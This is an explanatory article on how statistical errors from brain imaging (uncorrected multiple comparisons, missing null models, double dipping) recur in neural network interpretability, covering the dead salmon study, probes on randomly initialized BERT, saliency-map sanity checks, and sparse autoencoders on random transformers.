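# Statistical errors of neuroimaging in neural network interpretability

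## Why methods from brain imaging moved into the study of neural networks

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal activity and its weights, the numbers set during training. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity from outside the skull. Researchers in both fields record a very large number of parts of a system while it does a task, then try to infer what those parts do. Brain researchers had worked on that problem for decades before large language models existed, and interpretability researchers adopted many of their methods.

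The two fields also developed in similar ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability, notes that brain imaging developed as a complement to behavioural data because many explanations can fit the same inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers turned to internal activity for much the same reason. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further parallel. Neuroscientists began with single selective neurons, such as cells that respond to faces, and moved on to patterns across many cells. Researchers studying image-recognition networks began with single units that detect objects, and later found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the unit matters for the task.

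### What each experiment records

In an fMRI experiment, a person lies in a strong magnet and looks at pictures or performs a task while the scanner images the whole brain about every two seconds. The images show blood oxygen, an indirect measure of neural firing. Active tissue receives more oxygenated blood than it uses, so the signal there starts to rise about two seconds after the neural activity and peaks several seconds later. *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data* (Lindquist, 2008) gives typical dimensions. One image is a grid of 64 × 64 × 30 small boxes, or voxels (122,880 in total), each about 3 × 3 × 5 millimetres. A session yields between 100 and 2,000 images, and a study usually has 10 to 40 participants.

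Suppose the pictures show faces and houses. For each voxel, the researcher fits a linear model, y = Xβ + ε, where y is the voxel's signal over time, each column of X is the response that one condition should produce (allowing for the delay in blood flow), β contains the size of the response to each condition, and ε is noise. A contrast vector c specifies the comparison. With c = (1, −1), cᵀβ is the response to faces minus the response to houses, and a t-test checks whether it differs from zero. The researcher repeats the test at every voxel and maps the results. Neuroimagers call this mass-univariate analysis, and *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* (2026), a review of the field's methods, still describes it as the dominant framework for classical fMRI statistics.

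An interpretability experiment on a language model has a similar plan. Most language models are transformers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may at first carry features of both animals and sports, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. An attention head is a component within a layer that moves information from one position in the text to another. A unit is any single measured element, such as one coordinate of a layer's output.

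The researcher runs two kinds of prompt through the model, stores the values of the units, and compares them between the two kinds. A small open model commonly has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, which gives 131,072 units at every token, slightly more than the number of voxels in Lindquist's typical scan. If each layer has 32 attention heads, the model also has 1,024 heads. For a head, the researcher usually wants a summary of where it attends. For instance, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, scored heads by the average share of attention that each token gives to the token just before it.

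| | fMRI study | Language model study |
|---|---|---|
| Columns of the data table | roughly 100,000 voxels | roughly 100,000 units, or about 1,000 heads |
| Rows | 100 to 2,000 images per person | prompts, often tens to thousands |
| Contrast | one kind of stimulus minus another | one kind of prompt minus another |
| Wider sample | 10 to 40 people | often one or two trained models |

Both tables have few rows and a great many columns, which causes much of the trouble. Bzdok (2016), in *Classical Statistics and Statistical Learning in Imaging Neuroscience*, points out that a classical linear model with all the voxels as inputs would have no unique solution, because it would have far more unknowns than samples. Testing the columns one at a time avoids this problem but requires a hundred thousand tests.

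Three further tools closely resemble methods used in brain research. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some property, such as the tense of a verb, from a network's activations. Neuroimagers do the same with voxels and call it decoding. Ablation means switching off or replacing part of a network to see how its behaviour changes, much as neurologists study lesions. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. A well-known example is a group of attention heads that picks out the indirect object of a clause.

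### How researchers tell an effect from chance

A researcher might write 16 prompts, eight about people's beliefs and eight about physical objects, and find that one unit is more active on average for the belief prompts. The difference may be an accident of which prompts the researcher happened to write. The researcher can assess this with a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the kind of prompt had no effect on the unit. Calculating it requires a null model, meaning data or a network in which the effect is absent by construction.

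A permutation test builds the null model from the data already in hand. The researcher shuffles the labels "belief" and "object" among the 16 prompts, recalculates the difference, and repeats this B times. If b of the shuffled differences are at least as large as the real one, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

With 999 shuffles, of which three match or beat the real difference, p = 4/1,000 = 0.004.

The ones added in (b + 1)/(B + 1) account for the true labelling, which is one of the arrangements that chance could have produced. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains that when there is no effect, the real result is equally likely to land at any rank among the B + 1 results, so the chance that b or fewer shuffled results reach it is exactly (b + 1)/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) adds that the shuffles must yield arrangements that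 differ from one another and from the original, and that all the arrangements must be equally probable under the null hypothesis. Many software packages used the shortcut b/B, which can be zero. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes receive a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and those zeros survive every later correction.

A null model also needs enough random draws to show how widely chance results vary. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a study of attention-head circuits, includes a control that ablates randomly chosen heads, with the same number per layer as the set under study. In the model Pythia 1B, the tracked score was 4% before ablation and 36% after one random draw. Eight more draws averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%, so the first draw alone would have been a badly misleading estimate of the effect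 of random ablation. In a second model, OLMo 1B, all the draws fell within about one percentage point of each other, so one would have been enough.

If the researcher tests ten units instead of one at the usual threshold of 0.05, each test has a one in twenty chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one across ten independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Testing 122,880 voxels at the same threshold produces over 6,000 false positives on average in a brain that does not respond to the task. The problem also occurs in much smaller designs. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes an ordinary experiment with three factors, of two, three and three levels, where the chance of at least one spurious effect is 30%.

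Suppose the ten units have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, with the other five all above 0.2. Without correction, five units pass the 0.05 threshold. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Two units pass the resulting threshold of 0.005. The false discovery rate correction is less strict, and keeps the expected share of false positives among the reported findings at or below 5%. In its standard form, the researcher sorts the p-values, compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/10, finds the largest k that passes, and accepts the units with the k smallest p-values. The fourth p-value passes (0.018 against 0.020) and the fifth does not (0.030 against 0.025), so four units are accepted.

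With few prompts, a permutation test may be unable to produce p-values small enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for many units. Sixteen prompts split into two groups of eight allow only 12,870 different labellings, so no p-value can fall below about 0.00008. The Bonferroni threshold for 131,072 units is about 0.0000004, so no unit could pass, however strong its response. One solution is to record the largest difference across all units at each shuffle and compare every real difference with those maxima. Another is to write more prompts.

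Bzdok describes more than two decades of work to settle how brain imaging should correct for multiple comparisons. Researchers at first reported uncorrected or Bonferroni-corrected results, and later turned to false discovery rates and to thresholds for whole clusters of neighbouring voxels. A scan of a dead salmon became the best-known demonstration that uncorrected testing can produce false positives. However, these corrections do not prevent the error neuroscientists call double dipping, in which a researcher picks out promising units and then tests them on the same data.

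### Where a network differs from a brain

Studying a neural network avoids some of the difficulties of brain imaging. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by an interpretability researcher, lists the advantages. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of stimuli without noise, and return to exactly the same neurons if the first recording proves inadequate. They can inspect all the network's connections and their strengths, ablate parts of it trivially, and study the same model in laboratories around the world. Networks also have no counterpart to the scanner drift, heartbeat, breathing and head movement that an fMRI analyst has to model before looking for any effect.

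Null models are also easy to create for neural networks. A researcher can give a network random weights in moments and rerun the whole analysis, whereas nobody can produce a brain with the same anatomy and randomly rewired connections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists more specific variants, such as randomizing a single block of layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Each variant rules out a different explanation of the result. Because these comparisons are easy to run, omitting a null model is harder to excuse in interpretability than in brain imaging.

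Noise-free measurement does not remove sampling error, though. A unit gives the same value whenever the researcher repeats a prompt, but its average changes with a new set of 16 prompts. The belief prompts may happen to be longer or contain more proper names, and the unit may respond to that. The researcher still needs a p-value because the prompts are only a sample of those they could have written.

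The trained model may be a sample as well. Trott argues that most interpretability research aims at claims about language models in general but experiments on particular models, each with one architecture, one set of starting weights and one body of training data. Trott compared nine training runs, differing only in their random seed, for each of four sizes of the Pythia model. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in nearly every case at the same point, but their position in the network varied considerably more. The results therefore give more support for generalizing about when such heads appear than about where they are. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how heads come to handle ambiguous words, based its main analyses on two models. It left open whether its findings generalize across seeds, then examined the question in an appendix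 with nine runs of the smaller model.

Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the corresponding mistake in laboratory science as inflating the units of analysis. With ten participants measured once each, a correlation must reach 0.63 to be significant. If the researcher measures each person twice and treats the results as 20 independent points, 0.44 seems to be enough, although there are still only ten people. Similarly, 10,000 prompts through one model are a sample of one when the claim is about models in general. If the claim is only about that model, as it might be in a safety check before release, the objection doesn't apply, and the prompts are the relevant sample.

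### An early warning from a microprocessor

Neuroscience had evidence that clean data and unlimited access do not guarantee understanding before most current interpretability work began. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip family used in the Apple I and the Atari video game console. They used a simulation that exposes the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether each finding was correct.

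They first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. For another 200 it stopped two games, for 186 it stopped exactly one, and for 1,565 it had no effect. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and a given game happens to depend on some of them, so it would be wrong to call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor".

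Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a visual neuron is "tuned" to a stimulus, but the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Granger causality, which infers influence from whether one signal's past helps to predict another, correctly linked the chip's decoders to its status bits but missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall. A method that compresses the activity into a few components recovered the chip's clock and read-write signal but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

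Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods find real structure in the data but do not recover the hierarchy of registers, adders and logic gates that engineering students learn. They conceded that a brain is not a processor, and that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The second point is somewhat encouraging for interpretability researchers, who can write prompts that isolate a task far more narrowly than a video game does. However, Hu and colleagues note that after a researcher ablates an attention head, later components can partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the head was unimportant.

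The mistake with the Donkey Kong transistor was to infer that it exists for the game because the game fails without it. The lesion counts were correct, and correcting for multiple comparisons would not have prevented the mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates such errors, where the quantity measured differs from the quantity in the claim, from estimation errors such as uncorrected tests. It also describes two other problems, explanations that fit the system poorly and data that fit several incompatible explanations equally well.

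### What counts as an inherited error

An error counts as inherited when the same flawed inference appears in both fields, whether or not the interpretability researcher knowingly took the method from neuroscience. Someone who tests 100,000 units at a threshold of 0.05 and reports the ones that pass has made the same mistake as a neuroscientist who tests many voxels without correcting for multiple comparisons. A researcher who borrows a localizer from neuroscience and tests its output on fresh prompts, against a suitable null, has inherited the method without an error. Problems that depend on blood flow or head movement don't carry over to neural networks.

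## The dead salmon study and the same error in randomly initialized networks

The dead salmon study first appeared as a conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The poster described the subject as about 18 inches long, 3.8 pounds and "not alive at the time of scanning". The researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with 12 seconds of rest, and the scanner took 140 images in under six minutes.

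Bennett and colleagues compared the photograph and rest conditions voxel by voxel, as is standard, with a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster size of three voxels. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 were significant, and several of these formed a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. (The often-quoted figure of 130,000 voxels is the size of a typical fMRI volume.) At that threshold, chance alone would produce about eight significant voxels on average. Sixteen is unsurprising because the researchers had smoothed the images, as most fMRI researchers do. Smoothing makes the values of neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so false positives tend to occur in clusters. For the same reason, a minimum cluster size excludes fewer false positives than it seems to.

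They then repeated the test with two corrections. One limited the false discovery rate to 5%, and the other used an estimate of the images' smoothness to limit the chance of any false positives to 5%. Neither correction left any significant voxels, even when the researchers relaxed the limit to 25%.

For the full paper, published in 2010, Bennett and colleagues also checked 490 fMRI studies that five journals had published in 2008. Of these, 347 (71%) had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, only nine of 42 studies had. Many researchers who skipped the correction relied on a stricter threshold for each voxel and a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues objected that researchers used the same cutoffs whether they were testing 15,000 voxels or 45,000. They cited a simulation in which pure noise almost always produced clusters that passed a threshold of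 0.005 and a ten-voxel minimum.

Bennett's modest aim, as he described it in Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, was to get "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics" to start using basic corrections. Many readers concluded more broadly that fMRI itself is unreliable. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) blame this partly on the study's only brain image, which shows the red clusters before correction. The study reports the empty map after correction only in the text.

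The original data had been lost, so Taylor and colleagues scanned another dead salmon, this time showing it a flashing checkerboard. They again found clusters that disappeared after correction, and they printed the maps from before and after. They also printed the values below the threshold in fainter colours, which revealed a noisy pattern unrelated to the fish's anatomy. They reason that a cluster of noise can survive correction by luck, and a reader who sees only that cluster is unlikely to recognize it as noise. The same applies to an interpretability paper that shows only the attention heads above a threshold.

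### A network that has learned nothing

Interpretability researchers can create an equivalent of the dead salmon by giving a network random weights. Méloux and colleagues did this in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which appeared in December 2025 and at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They use "dead salmon" narrowly, to mean a full analysis that returns an explanation even though the system is known to contain no relevant mechanism.

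In one example, researchers took BERT, an early language model from Google, and replaced its trained weights with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's token vectors at each layer. They then reduced these averages to principal components, the directions along which the sentences vary most, and correlated each component with the label "positive" or "negative". Some of these correlations had p < 0.05. They also trained a simple probe on each layer, and these probes had some success predicting the sentiment of sentences they had not seen.

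The correlations closely resemble the dead salmon result. Méloux and colleagues deliberately left them uncorrected and don't expect them to survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss. Suppose a probe labels 60% of 1,000 new sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error of a guesser's score is about 1.6 percentage points, so the probe is more than six standard errors above chance, with a p-value of roughly 10⁻¹⁰. This would pass a Bonferroni correction for 131,072 tests, and collecting more sentences would only make the p-value smaller.

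Correction works for the fish because the fish had no response, and its significant voxels were noise. The probe's accuracy on the random network is real. A review that contains "awful" already differs from one that contains "superb" before any layer has processed it, and random layers pass much of the difference on. In the simplest case, a random layer multiplies its input x by a random square matrix W, so its output is h = Wx. If a probe can read sentiment from the input as aᵀx, another probe can read it from the output with the weights b = (W⁻¹)ᵀa, because

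bᵀh = aᵀW⁻¹Wx = aᵀx.

A random square matrix almost always has an inverse, so this layer loses no information. Real layers also mix tokens and apply nonlinear functions, which destroys some information but far from all of it.

Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for testing whether a trained network has learned to compute sentiment. Beating chance shows only that the sentences contain information about their sentiment. The researcher should instead compare the trained network with an untrained one given the same sentences.

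### The test against random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a hypothesis test:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits. For a probe, T could be accuracy on new sentences.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the result, T_obs.
3. Make B networks with the same architecture and new random weights. Apply the entire method to each one, including training a new probe, and record the B results.
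4. Count the random networks whose result is at least as large as T_obs. If there are b of them, the permutation-test formula gives p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

The test is valid for any number of random networks, but using fewer raises the smallest possible p-value, which is about 0.048 with 20 networks and 0.0099 with 100.

The third step has to repeat the whole method, including training a new probe on the random network. A probe taken from the trained network would fail there simply because the two networks store the same information in different directions, and the comparison would exaggerate the trained network's advantage.

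### Three probing experiments

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of information that researchers often look for in language models. In each experiment, they used 100 random networks and ten-fold cross-validation, which means they split the data into ten parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other nine.

The first experiment used film reviews again, this time with 1,000 sentences and the trained BERT as well as random ones. At every layer of the trained model, the probe beat random guessing by a wide margin, but its results were statistically indistinguishable from those on the random networks. This probe, on these averaged vectors and with this many sentences, therefore doesn't provide evidence that BERT learns about sentiment. It doesn't show that BERT learns nothing about sentiment either, since the gap between the trained and random networks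 tended to widen in the later layers.

For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, they trained a probe on the vectors of individual tokens in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers significantly outperformed the random networks. The effect was also substantially smaller when measured against random networks instead of the usual baseline of always guessing the most common category. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the word itself, since "the" is a determiner wherever it appears and a random network preserves which word it received. The evidence for learning is how far the trained model's accuracy exceeds that of the random networks.

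In the third experiment, Méloux and colleagues used a set of place names published by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had argued that language models contain linear representations of space. They ran the names through Pythia-160M, a small open model, and trained a regression to predict latitude and longitude from the residual stream. They scored it by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the regression accounts for. For their random networks, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and randomized only the layers above.

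The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 standard deviations of the random results. This is very strong evidence of a difference, but a small one. Most of the geographic information that the probe finds was already in the embeddings.

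In the geography result, random layers damage the information they receive, which is why R² falls from 0.45 on the raw embeddings to 0.38. A trained network whose layers merely passed the embeddings along would keep the 0.45 and beat the random networks. To show that trained layers add geographical information, a researcher needs to show that they also score higher than the raw embeddings.

Tests against random networks also need correction for multiple comparisons. This version of BERT has 12 layers, so testing each layer separately means running 12 tests. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, but with 100 random networks no p-value can fall below 0.0099. The researcher would need at least 239 random networks to reach the threshold. As with shuffled labels, an option that requires fewer networks is to compare each trained layer's score with the highest score from each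 random network.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

Méloux and colleagues place these results within a broader classification of failures:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result reflects chance variation, or the researcher omits a correction | Significant voxels in a dead salmon |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A linear probe for a property that the network stores in a nonlinear form |
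| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits that both reproduce a behaviour |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another | A successful probe as evidence that a network computes sentiment |

The random BERT example involves two of these problems. Leaving its correlations uncorrected is an estimation error, and treating the probe's accuracy as a sign of learned computation is a mismatch. Standard statistics can deal with estimation error, and null networks can expose much of the mismatch. Researchers can reveal misspecification by reporting how much error remains under their best explanation. Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because a better estimate of uncertainty doesn't help researchers choose between explanations that fit equally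 well.

Classifying the errors matters because they need different remedies. A researcher who answers a "dead salmon" criticism with a Bonferroni correction fixes the correlations but leaves the probe as misleading as before.

### Choosing the right null model

Méloux and colleagues list several null models, and the right one depends on the claim.

| Null model | What it preserves | Question for the researcher |
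|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its inputs | Are the activations related to the label at all? |
| All weights random | The architecture and inputs | Would an untrained network give the same result? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The vectors for individual tokens | Do trained layers do better than random ones on the same embeddings? |
| One random block of layers | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
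| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and everything a linear probe could read | Does the result depend on particular units? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Does the result depend on later training? |

Brain imaging researchers also shuffle labels to check their results. Science News' *Trawling the brain* describes a study in which Schlaggar and colleagues found 13 brain regions that differed between men and women during a language task. When they regrouped the participants into random mixed-sex groups, 14 regions differed, which showed that the original differences were no more numerous than chance would produce. The probe on the random BERT would pass the same check, because the labels really are related to the words in the sentences.

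The wrong null can make a test useless. Rotating the activations at random mixes all the units together but leaves a standard linear probe exactly as accurate as before, so it can't test claims about what the probe can decode. It is a good test of the claim that one particular unit represents sentiment, because that claim should fail after rotation. The geography experiment kept the trained embeddings, which contained some of the geographical information. The test could therefore isolate only the layers' contribution, and could not show whether training had produced the information as a whole.

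Méloux and colleagues call the correction of dead salmon artifacts "a low bar". A probe result that beats a random network still has several possible explanations. A probe detects what is present in the activations, not what affects the output, so the trained network may encode a property without using it. Showing that the network uses the property requires an intervention such as ablation. The network may instead have learned something correlated with the property. A probe for sentiment might succeed because the network distinguishes reviews of horror films from reviews of comedies. Comparison with a random network would not reveal this if the random network preserves genre less well than the trained one.

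### Random weights and saliency maps

Researchers who explain image classifiers adopted random networks as a check several years before the salmon comparison. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Many methods compute it from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a map is useful for debugging a model only if it changes when the model's weights change. For example, the gradient of f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

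They tested this by randomizing the weights all at once, cumulatively from one layer to the next, or in a single layer while keeping the others fixed, and comparing each new map with the original. A second test compared a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, the tests showed that the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM don't depend on the model's parameters. These maps can still be convincing, because a map that traces the edges of a bird looks like an explanation of why the network answered "bird", even if the network has random weights.

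*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images, and that guided backpropagation's earlier failure was partly due to the images used. When a picture contains a single object, a map that outlines the object may look right whatever the network has learned. The paper's experiments used pictures containing more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and compared a network trained to identify the shape, a network trained to identify the digit, and a random network. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of the random network.

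Methods that pass the test also call for caution. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found, as the original study had, that methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomized weights. It also suggested that randomizing the weights makes the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a map may change after randomization mainly because it has become noisy, and the change would be little evidence that the original map was correct. Neither study had known correct maps for ordinary images to compare against.

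The check remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier called HiT, randomized the network's layers from the deepest to the shallowest and measured the correlation between the maps from before and after. The correlation was low, and the paper took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights. To show that the maps highlight the right regions, the researchers would need to test them on images in which the relevant region is known, like the pictures with two objects.

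### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem for language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers try to infer what a feature represents from the texts on which it is active. Because a dictionary can contain many thousands of features, they often automate this step by having a language model describe each feature, then scoring the description by how well it predicts where the feature will be active.

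In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and obtained features that seemed interpretable. An earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The newer title is more precise about the problem, which lies in the scores that researchers use to judge the features.

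The probing experiments suggest that this happens because a random transformer preserves much of the information about which token it received. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active only on the word "river". The description "the word river" would be accurate and score highly, although the network has learned nothing about rivers. A feature can thus score highly simply by reflecting the input. The features of trained models may still be meaningful, since two networks can receive the same average score for very different kinds of features. Researchers would need a measure that separates features tied to single words from those that respond to the same idea in different words.

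*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since extended the comparison beyond random transformers by testing whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines at all. Méloux and colleagues argue that many proposed improvements to interpretability methods are already statistical remedies, such as limits on a probe's capacity, cross-validation and random baselines, which researchers have introduced one case at a time. This is their reply to some researchers who would treat these failures as problems with particular methods, which better methods will solve. The history of saliency maps supports their reply, but it also shows that the random-network check itself needs scrutiny, because the same method, guided backpropagation, failed the check on one set of images and passed it on another.

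## Double dipping: choosing units and testing them on the same data

Researchers studying a large network usually select the units or attention heads that respond most strongly to some contrast, then describe what they do. Double dipping, or circular analysis, means doing both on the same data. Every measurement combines a true effect with noise, so this selection favours units whose noise happened to increase their measured response. The same noise remains when researchers measure the chosen units again on the same prompts.

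### An example in pure noise

Suppose a researcher records 131,072 units, as in the small language model described earlier, while the model reads n prompts about beliefs and n about objects. Suppose also that every value is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, so no unit distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. The researcher calculates a t-value for each unit and keeps the top 1%, or 1,311 units.

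The usual measure of effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the unit's standard deviation. It equals t × √(2/n), so the average effect among the selected units is their average t-value multiplied by √(2/n). In a normal distribution, the top 1% starts at 2.326 and has an average of

φ(2.326)/0.01 = 0.02665/0.01 ≈ 2.67,

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The t-distribution has heavier tails, which raises the average to 2.68 with 240 prompts of each kind and to 3.02 with 10.

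| Prompts of each kind | Average t of the top 1% | √(2/n) | Average effect, same prompts | Expected effect, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 2.68 | 0.091 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.02 | 0.447 | 1.35 | 0 |

The average effect size of 1.35 uses each unit's estimated standard deviation, as published effect sizes normally do. With the true standard deviation, the average is 1.11. The first average is higher because a unit can also get a high t-value when its standard deviation is underestimated by chance.

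If the researcher averages the 1,311 units into a single score and tests it on the same 480 prompts, the score differs between the two kinds of prompt by about 96 standard errors, even though the expected difference on new prompts is zero. Averaging cancels most of the noise within each kind of prompt but keeps the differences that the units were selected for.

### Demonstrations from brain imaging

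Two papers from 2009 brought the problem to wide attention in neuroscience. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, reflects the object's category and the person's task. They used all the scanning runs to select voxels that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. Then they trained a simple classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones.

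The classifier identified both category and task with over 90% accuracy, but random numbers put through the same steps gave equivalent results. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, task decoding also fell to chance, while category decoding fell to about 75% and remained significant. The original analysis had trained and tested the classifier on separate runs, but information from the test runs leaked in because they had been used to help choose the voxels.

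A second demonstration shows that the error can occur even when the effect is real and the correction is strict. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C or D. They searched for it with the contrast A minus D, corrected for multiple comparisons, and found it in the right place. They then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations and at 0.01 in nine, because the search was more likely to select voxels with positive noise during A, especially at the edge of the region.

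They also checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to judge. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion might be small or might not affect the main claim.

Discover's *Voodoo Neuroscience Revisited* recounts one case in which the criticism overturned some published conclusions. Grill-Spector and colleagues reported in 2006 that individual voxels in face-selective regions have a variety of stable preferences. Baker and colleagues applied the same analysis to voxels from the nasal cavity and found a similar variety. Grill-Spector and colleagues quickly accepted that some of their conclusions were wrong.

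### The dispute over "voodoo correlations"

The other 2009 paper, *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* by Vul, Harris and colleagues, examined studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and questionnaire scores. One study of 13 people, for example, found a correlation of 0.88 between activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and distress at social rejection. The paper argued that correlations this high should be very rare. The dispute got its name from the paper's original title, "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience".

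Their argument relies on reliability, which is how well a measure agrees with itself when a researcher repeats it. Unreliable measures weaken any correlation between them:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_A × reliability_B).

Vul and colleagues estimated that personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and fMRI measures rarely above 0.7. Even a perfect underlying relationship would therefore produce an expected correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (they give 0.74). A single higher correlation could be due to chance in a small sample, but they found many among 274 significant correlations in 55 articles.

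Vul and colleagues asked the articles' authors how they had calculated their correlations, and received details for 53 articles. In 28 of them, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality score, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from these articles. Vul and colleagues reproduced the pattern with simulated noise for ten people and 10,000 voxels. With ten people, a voxel needs a correlation of at least 0.7 to pass p < 0.01, so any voxel that passes will show a high correlation, even in noise. The scatterplots also look convincing, because the voxels were selected for having points that fall close to a line.

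The same bias can create a false difference between groups. One study found that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while another region showed the reverse. The researchers had selected the insula voxel for its correlation in men and the other voxel for its correlation in women, so selection had inflated only one of the two correlations in each comparison.

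Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, defended the criticized studies, including the one on social rejection, which Lieberman had co-authored. They argued that a whole-brain regression is a valid single-step method for finding regions with reliable correlations, and that the survey had covered only how researchers plotted their data afterwards. If the threshold was correct, this is a good defence of the claim that a correlation exists, but it doesn't justify the size of the correlation in the plot. The size matters because a correlation of 0.96 accounts for 92% of the variation in a trait, while a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1%.

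The thresholds were not always correct. The social rejection study used the same ten-voxel minimum that Bennett and colleagues criticized, and Vul and colleagues calculated that a valid minimum would have been 41 voxels. According to Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, Vul and colleagues later described this as a separate and more serious error, because it leaves no evidence of any effect. They knew of only two papers that had made this error at the time.

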